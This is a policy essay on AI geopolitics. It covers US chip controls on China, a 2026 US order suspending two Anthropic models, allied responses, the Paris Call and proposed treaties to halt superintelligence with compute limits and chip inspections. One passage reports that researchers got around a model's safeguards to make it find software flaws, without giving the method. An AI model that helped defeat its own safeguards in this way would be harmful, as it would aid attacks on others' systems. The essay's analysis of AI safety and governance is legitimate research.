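The assurance game shows how an offer of chips could make restraint easier for China. Suppose China would lose 5 by holding back while the allies raced and gain 1 if both sides held back. It would then need to be at least 83 percent confident that the allies would hold back too. If the allies promise it chips worth 2 for as long as both sides observe a verified limit, its gain from matching their restraint rises to 3, and the confidence it needs falls to about 63 percent. The allies' leverage shrinks as China's chip industry improves. If Chinese factories could make similar chips, the promise might be worth only 0.5, and China would need to be about 77 percent confident.

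The United States has not publicly made an offer of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. The United States asked for 25 percent of the revenue in return and did not require limits on Chinese AI development.

China showed little eagerness to buy. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the H200 in. In late February Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had yet to earn anything from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports. Chinese developers may still have had a use for the chip, but their government was discouraging purchases. Some could also rent better chips overseas, an option that the November rule is meant to remove. The weak orders suggest that Beijing would rather put up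 with a shortage than depend on a supplier that can cut it off. If so, chips are a poorer bargaining tool than supporters of denial assume.

### How China has responded

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said the United States was suppressing Chinese high-tech industries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the matter through consultation (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Beijing would probably have complained whether or not it felt threatened.

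American officials have given Chinese leaders reason to think the United States is trying to contain China, though. Shortly before the 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' computing power for civilian as well as military AI. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the controls would stay in place however China changed its military behaviour.

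It is harder to establish how much the controls have sped up China's chip industry, because China's drive for self-sufficiency began before them. Beijing created a national chip investment fund in 2014. The fund's third phase, in May 2024, was its largest, at about $47.5 billion. According to official statistics, Chinese factories made 451 billion chips in 2024, up from 324 billion in 2022. But 2022 was a poor year, and most of the chips were simple ones for products such as cars and appliances, so the total is almost useless for judging China's progress in AI chips.

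Lithography is a better test of whether export controls push China to develop its own equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China might have tried to build such a machine anyway, but once it could not buy one from ASML, it had to build its own. Chinese chipmakers that had preferred foreign equipment also gained a strong reason to help domestic suppliers improve.

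China has also begun building its own controls. On October 16, 2026, it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

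The draft came a month before the American rule, so it cannot be retaliation. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, which is also one of Washington's reasons for its controls. Each government now treats the other's access to its AI technology as a danger. The draft is narrower than the American controls in one important respect, because it leaves remote access open while the United States is closing it.

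The chip controls have probably slowed China's AI developers but also strengthened China's resolve to do without American chips. The slowdown is greatest now and will fade as Chinese factories improve. Unlike NATO's missile decision, the controls came with no offer to negotiate, and the allies will have less to bargain with if they wait until China can make its own chips.

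## The June 2026 order that cut allies off from American models

American chip controls mainly target China, but in June 2026 the United States used export law in a way that also affected allies. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The government lifted the order after 18 days, but the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5 until September, and by then Anthropic had a newer version.

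### The order of June 12

Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In April the company shared an earlier Mythos model with selected institutions through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. By June about 200 institutions in 15 countries had access, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body to join.

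The next day President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Within hours, nobody could use either model.

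Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the department probably relied on its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation, a power it had already used to block chip sales to China. It is unclear whether the law allows this, because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access.

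The government was worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make the model identify flaws in software. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the result was comparable to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no company could make a model impossible to trick. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nobody could release a new frontier model. The company later tested eight other models on the most serious example in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)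 reports that all eight, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce it, which suggests that the order kept very little from China.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. One member told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute had also found ways around the safeguards before the launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Anthropic answers that no tester had found a "universal" method, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Both statements could be true, and neither settles how many narrow weaknesses a government should tolerate.

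The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Allies therefore had to consider that they might lose access to a model because of a dispute in Washington that had nothing to do with them.

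### Who lost access and how it returned

Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, so American customers lost them too. The order did not apply to the company's older models, so Glasswing members should have been able to keep using the April preview. However, The News International reported that their research stopped immediately. ENISA did not yet have access because it was still negotiating the terms. Britain's institute had tested both new models before their release.

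Americans got Mythos 5 back first. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to a group of American companies and institutions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". The same day, OpenAI said it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

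The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give American agencies earlier access to new models and to provide computing power for testing them. None of these terms gave allied governments any assurance.

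Foreign institutions were still waiting for Mythos 5 in July. ENISA had it by September 10, eleven weeks after the first American organisations got it back. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that neither ENISA nor Britain's institute got the newer Mythos 5.1. The order only partly caused ENISA's delay, because Anthropic and the EU had also spent months arguing over the type and scope of access.

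According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all early access. In October the administration reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in bdnews24's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

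Allies still do not know the rules because, as of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework might prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What allies said

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he thought it good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models. He told the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if they might shut it off at any moment. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged countries to find more than one source of AI. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the six non-American governments were "quite annoyed and upset".

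The most concrete idea at the summit was a "trusted partners" scheme, which would exempt certain countries or companies from the ban so that they could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders' joint statement did not guarantee anyone access. The closest allies have come to a guarantee is ENISA's belated access and the October reversal on British testing, and Washington could undo either.

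The House of Lords debated the order on June 16. Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a national weakness. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". At that price Britain would get a fallback for everyday work rather than a rival to Mythos. Another member defended the US government, saying it had used the legislation available to it to respond to a security flaw and had no hidden agenda.

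The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not commit to building a national model. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records her saying that Britain wanted "leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning technologies that other countries could not do without. The government was putting £500 million into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. If the United States needed British chip technology, it would have something to lose by cutting Britain off.

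### What allies did

Allied governments have done less than their speeches suggested, and much of what they have done began before June 12. Britain's £1.6 billion was existing policy. The European Commission had proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies before the order. It acknowledged in a July 7 action plan that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque decisions often determine who can use them. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) doubt that Europe can build fast enough to change this.

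France promised more money for its own AI industry, which Macron presented as insurance in case international cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026). The German armed forces had rejected contracts with Palantir, an American data company, because they wanted control of their data, and the French and German intelligence agencies were working with European suppliers. These decisions are consistent with France's push for self-reliance, but The News International gives no evidence that the order caused them, and Palantir's software is not a frontier model. European officials also promoted the French company Mistral as the EU's only major home-grown competitor at the frontier.

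On June 25, 13 days after the order, the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration. At the event, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive" (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but said Washington had released its most advanced models carefully so that attackers could not use them against its friends.

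The EU's reasons are less clear. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had said at the G7 lunch that Europe and America had "complementary strengths", with American companies making the best models and European industry putting them to use (The National, 2026). On that view, the order made good relations with Washington more urgent. The declaration was also non-binding, so signing it required little of the EU. The signature is weak evidence that the EU trusted the United States, because a government that feels dependent on another may join its projects out of caution.

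### The McMahon Act

Britain had a similar experience after the Second World War. At Quebec in August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to develop the atomic bomb together, and British scientists moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed it. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about these secret agreements when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The act prohibited sharing information on nuclear weapons with any other country. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which included a British physicist, had made Congress more anxious about secrecy.

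In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. Britain tested one off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952, and a hydrogen bomb five years later. The US Congress then amended the law to allow sharing with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, a condition only Britain met. Britain and the United States signed a new agreement on July 3, 1958.

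This history suggests that an ally excluded from AI can develop the technology itself, even during severe economic hardship. It also suggests that doing so can restore access, because a country with its own version learns less from its partner and can offer something in return. Baroness Lloyd's strategy relies on the same kind of bargain, but with chips instead of bombs.

Britain might have built a bomb even without the McMahon Act. In December 1945, months before it passed, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. They also wanted the prestige. In October 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain had to have the bomb "with a bloody Union Jack on top of it", after his American counterpart had talked down to him.

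Several differences between 1946 and 2026 also make a new national project less likely. Nuclear sharing stopped for 12 years, while Fable 5 was back within three weeks. British scientists had helped design the American bomb and took much of the knowledge home, whereas few allied governments have people who have trained a frontier model. A bomb remains useful for decades, but a country that trained a model as good as Mythos 5 would have to replace it within months to stay near the frontier. Britain could not buy an atomic bomb from anyone in 1946, but a government that loses one American model can turn to another, or to a European or Chinese one.

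### When an ally has reason to build its own

A simple calculation shows how these alternatives affect an ally's choice. Suppose that a long loss of access to American models would cost an ally 50. It could spend 2 on arranging a second supplier, which would halve that loss, or 10 on its own frontier model, which would reduce it by 90 percent. The table shows the ally's total expected cost for different chances of a cutoff. If the chance is 20 percent, the total with a second supplier is 2 + 0.2 × 25, or 7.

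| Chance of a long cutoff | No preparation | Second supplier | Own frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2.5 | 3.25 | 10.25 |
| **20%** | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| **50%** | 25 | 14.5 | 12.5 |

With these invented numbers, an ally should do nothing if the chance of a cutoff is below 8 percent, find a second supplier if it is between 8 and 40 percent, and build its own model if it is above 40 percent. One short interruption might raise the estimate from 5 to 20 percent. Repeated interruptions, or one long one, could raise it above 40. This fits the allies' behaviour since June. They have talked mostly about diversification and committed little new money to frontier models.

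The second supplier may be Chinese. Five US senators warned the administration on August 3, 2026 that unpredictable restrictions encourage companies and governments to adopt Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to deploy. They pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order, though that reflects investors' hopes and doesn't show that any government switched. War on the Rocks makes the same argument as the senators about every unpredictable pause in access. If allies do turn to a Chinese supplier, a cutoff gives Chinese developers more customers and makes allies less willing to confront Beijing, but it doesn't add a developer to the race.

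If an ally does build a frontier model, the effect on the race depends on how the ally behaves. In the model of racing teams, an extra competitor matters less if its enmity is low, as France's or Britain's towards the United States probably would be. The bigger concern is that a late starter seeking independence has to catch up quickly, and its government may be reluctant to let safety tests delay the project. Any limit on frontier AI would also need the agreement of one more government.

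Some people would welcome another developer. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 leaders that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. He would benefit from such a policy. Others propose that middle powers build models jointly, which would at least add one competitor instead of several.

### The case for strict control

The United States still has reason not to share every model with its allies. Each institution that receives a powerful hacking tool is another place from which someone could steal it. Nuclear history supports this worry, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The Hugging Face break-in, a month after the order, made the government's general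 concern look more reasonable.

A government may also need to act before it can consult anyone. If the flaw in Fable's safeguards had been as serious as Sacks believed, leaving the model online during weeks of talks with allies would have given foreign intelligence agencies time to exploit it. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

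However, the order was a poor way to do this, because nationality is a bad guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, the order would have left Fable 5 available to American criminals while taking it away from the British and German engineers who protect power grids. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the French government argued that denying such models to allies is itself dangerous when they need better tools to defend energy, water and health networks. Banks and software companies operate across borders, so a flaw left unfixed in Frankfurt can do damage in New York.

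The September policy of testing models in the United States first is easier to defend. A short head start lets American agencies repair their own systems, and an ally can plan around a delay if it knows how long the delay will last. But the administration did not announce a time limit.

Clear rules would remove some of an ally's reasons to build its own model. The five senators, who also support serious controls, asked for public standards and an explanation of how the government would avoid disrupting allies' access. But if the rules always gave allies weaker models, an ally might still want its own. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that different partners will get different models on different terms, and argues that American leverage will last only if allies find those terms credible.

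The 1958 agreement suggests that strict control and dependable access can coexist. It covers some of the most dangerous information either government possesses, restricts who may see it, and is still in force. An equivalent for AI could name the allied agencies entitled to test each new model, set the longest delay they would face, and, except in an emergency, require consultation before either side suspended access. Washington would have to give up some of its freedom to act as it did on June 12, and that concession would give allies reason to believe its promise of access.

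## The Paris Call and plans for a coalition of middle powers

Even guaranteed access to American models would leave allies with no say in how fast the United States and China develop AI. Several groups have proposed ways to give some influence to middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight. The proposals range from sharing tests to claiming a right to use force against dangerous AI projects.

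### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration for governments, companies and research groups. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes it as a continuation of talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian.

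The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, drawing on the allied testing network. They would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to share information about serious incidents, and governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

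Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, even one still in training or used only inside the company. Any agreed pause in AI development would need that ability. But Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* points out that the declaration gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown.

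Some of the promises have large exceptions. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without admitting any new testers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They set no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The most serious gap is that the declaration sets no common limit on risk. If the shared tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the declaration would not require anyone to delay its release.

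The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list of signatories but omits Sakana AI. All three countries had joined the meeting, so they may have signed late, or the Dutch government may have mistaken participants for signatories. Stanciuc still counted six countries that evening. The declaration remains open, but no others appear to have signed by early December.

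The published texts also differ on verification. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the subjects that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word. Neither the Dutch nor the Élysée text explains what the signatories would verify or how.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States, which did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and ABC Color's account mentions no EU representative among the participants. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be a main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 may be a more useful place to discuss restraint, because both the United States and China are members.

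The Paris Call is unlikely to slow the race, though it does not add a new competitor to it. A signatory that delayed a model for safety reasons could fall behind other developers, because the declaration does not require them to wait. Faster warnings of accidents could prevent some misunderstandings, as other confidence-building measures do, but mainly among countries that already trust each other.

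### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a more ambitious plan, in which middle powers would build their own frontier model. Its 29 authors include researchers from Oxford, the Quebec institute Mila and the South Korean university KAIST, as well as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation LawZero supports the Paris Call.

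In their view, a country without a frontier model has two bad options. If it relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy its data, raise prices or cut it off, as the United States did in June 2026. If it avoids foreign AI, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. Few countries could afford to build a frontier model alone. The table shows the blueprint's rough projections of the cost of the most expensive training run and computing cluster, in billions of dollars. Other forecasts are much higher.

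| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training run** | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| **Computing cluster** | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so partners can share the cost. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences to use the results. Most of the work would take place at a few central sites. Governments would supervise the project, but its managers would make decisions without waiting for every member to agree. The closest precedents are the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

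The partners would start with far less computing power than the United States or China. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China 231,000, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partners can make up for this with new methods, as DeepSeek did, and by concentrating on reliability. They also think the partners could attract the researchers they need, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes people from elsewhere who now work for American companies, and being highly cited does not show that someone knows how to train a frontier model.

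The money and computing power are also arriving slowly. Abecassis and colleagues expected the EU to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the EU did not invite bids until July 30, 2026, when it sought up to seven gigafactories, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. By comparison, five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings this year. The partners would also have to buy most of their chips from American companies, so the US government could still delay the project by refusing export licences.

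Cheaper alternatives, such as freely downloadable models, may be good enough. The blueprint puts these about three months behind the best closed models in some abilities and more than six months behind overall. A hospital could probably tolerate that delay, though an agency defending a power grid might not. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments may stop companies from releasing such models once they become dangerous enough. An article from Forethought, a research organisation, nevertheless advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI because catching up with the United States would be so hard. It recommends that they build up their factories, robotics and chip industries instead.

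If the partnership succeeded, it would add a competitor to the race. In the model of racing teams, when enmity is 0.5, μ is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33 percent. Abecassis and colleagues hope that the project's commitment to safety would attract researchers and force other developers to be more careful to keep their own. But the partnership would have promised its members a model near the frontier, so it would have a reason to hurry whenever the frontier moved.

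A new frontier developer would also complicate any later agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that coordination gets harder as AI development spreads, because more governments have to be satisfied. Abecassis and colleagues see the need to satisfy the partners as an advantage, since it would give them more weight in negotiations. Whether that helped slow the race would depend on what the partners asked for.

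### Specialised strengths and small groups

Other researchers think middle powers should accept some dependence and make themselves harder to ignore. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with the United States or China, share control with other countries, or use AI from several suppliers in case one fails.

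Chatham House presents the UAE as an example of how to align with the United States from a position of strength. The country used its money, energy and location to obtain American data centres and advanced models. But the American chip rule of November 2026 also applied to the UAE, so a good bargain can lose value when the stronger partner changes its rules.

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, testing and computing power, while each country kept control of how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls a product than about its price. Japan has factory data and robotics expertise, South Korea makes memory chips, and Europe has large industrial customers. Governments would promise to buy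 from one another's companies, which would give those companies enough income to grow.

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), published by Cambridge University's Bennett School, likewise favours small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths over seeking complete independence. Small groups can usually agree faster than large ones, but they have less money and a smaller market.

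Even Brookings' limited plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. China is already a formidable competitor in industrial AI, with 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

American opposition is another risk. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The apparent target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members. Brookings warns that the wording is broad enough to cover groups with no connection to China. Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send the letter.

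Most of these strategies would neither slow the race nor add a frontier competitor. A system that runs a port safely does not need to rival the best general-purpose model, although the shared training runs Brookings proposes could grow into a frontier project. Countries with something to trade might feel less need for a frontier model of their own. They could also ask the United States for restraint in return for essential parts and machines, but Brookings advises against using supplies to apply pressure because this would invite a confrontation.

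### Deterring superintelligence

One proposed treaty would deliberately use that pressure to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. The term is much narrower than the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence".

The reasoning comes from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one individually. It calls allying with a superpower a "Vassal's Wager", a bet that the superpower will win, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and then respect its allies' independence.

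Under the proposed treaty, middle powers would act together and invite the superpowers to join later. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its people. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions. The pressure would then increase in stages:

1. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services.
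2. If a country outside the treaty's inspection system crossed agreed red lines in AI research, all members would penalise it together. They would begin with tighter export controls and move on to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and claim a right to defend themselves by force.

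Agreeing on the red lines and penalties in advance would make the threat more predictable and spread any retaliation among the members. As the group grew, countries would lose more by staying out. Its supporters hope that one superpower would eventually join to put pressure on the other.

Timing matters because sanctions must be harsher once a superpower expects racing to bring permanent dominance. Suppose the superpowers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each values mutual restraint at 3 and racing against a restrained rival at 4. Sanctions that reduce the payoff from racing by more than 1 would make restraint the better response to a restrained rival. But if a superpower expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance worth 10, sanctions must reduce that payoff by more than 7. Critics of the treaty object that a government expecting superintelligence within two to five years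 would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at dominance. Supporters answer that this is why the plan includes the use of force, and that sanctions could at least buy time.

The United States could also retaliate against members one at a time, offering each a better deal for leaving. The first version of the plan included no defense against this. A supporter later suggested heavy penalties for members that left, but acknowledged that the treaty would hold only if governments were deeply convinced of the danger. Many of the likely members also depend on American military protection, which would be hard to replace with promises from one another.

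The threat of force is the least credible part. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model counts as one. Any state that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would risk war with a nuclear power. *The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce an agreement. That reasoning is weaker for middle powers, because a country with no frontier AI project gives up little by promising not to start one.

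An embargo on both superpowers could also do more new damage to the American AI programme than to the Chinese one. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply machines and memory that American AI depends on, but China has already lost access to many of these goods and is trying to replace them. Washington might therefore see the embargo as helping China.

The treaty does not add a competitor to the AI race, and it could slow the race if enough countries joined while superintelligence still seemed distant. If they joined late, the superpowers might rush to finish building superintelligence before the penalties took effect.

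### MIRI's agreement between the United States and China

The middle-power treaty would push the superpowers into an inspection system, and its supporters suggest one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Under the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), the United States and China would lead from the start and bring in other countries. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

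The main limits apply to the number of calculations, known as floating-point operations, that a computer performs to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² operations** | No approval needed |
| **From 10²² to 10²⁴** | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned |
| **Further training of an existing model, above 10²³** | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could again train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that caused alarm in Washington in January 2025. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

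Better methods would weaken the limits over time. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could do with one operation what once took 27. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

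### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be slow. But after three years of improvement in methods, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 27 days.

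Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories can make them. Inspectors would watch those factories and approve sales. They would also check whether chips at monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones. This would require physical access at first, because the technology for checking a chip's activity remotely is immature. A site whose activity they could not verify would have to close.

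The search would have to be very thorough. One percent of the American computing power in the blueprint's estimate for October 2025 equals about 10,800 H100s. If these chips were hidden together, they could reach the 10²⁴ limit in a little over a day at full speed. A run 100 times larger would take three to four months at full speed and longer in practice, giving inspectors and intelligence agencies a better chance of finding the site.

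### How it would work without trust

Scher and colleagues assume that each superpower will suspect the other of hiding chips. MIRI's *Summary* says that American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve every monitored training run. An international technical body could examine the code and data inside the facility, so neither would have to leave it, and could pause a run that alarmed it. Each superpower would also use its own intelligence services to look for cheating. The joint inspections resemble those between Argentina and Brazil, though MIRI draws more on American-Soviet treaties and the IAEA.

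Such checks reduce the trust each side needs, but the agreement, as described, would let either country block an inspection of its own site. Its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously. A refusal would at least warn the other side that something might be wrong. In 1946, Bernard Baruch insisted that punishment not be subject to a veto, to avoid a similar problem.

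A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help remove its ability to build superintelligence. A country leaving in order to race would have little reason to cooperate. Other members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. The threat of such attacks between nuclear powers is hardly more credible than it is in the middle-power treaty.

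### Whether governments would accept it

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, the world would lose the benefits of better AI, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. But Scher and colleagues think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater danger to freedom.

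Their case depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and many experts they cite estimate the risk at about that level. A government that believes the danger is real but much smaller, or that developers can learn to control AI as they go, would consider a halt lasting decades far too great a sacrifice. By the draft's own account, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

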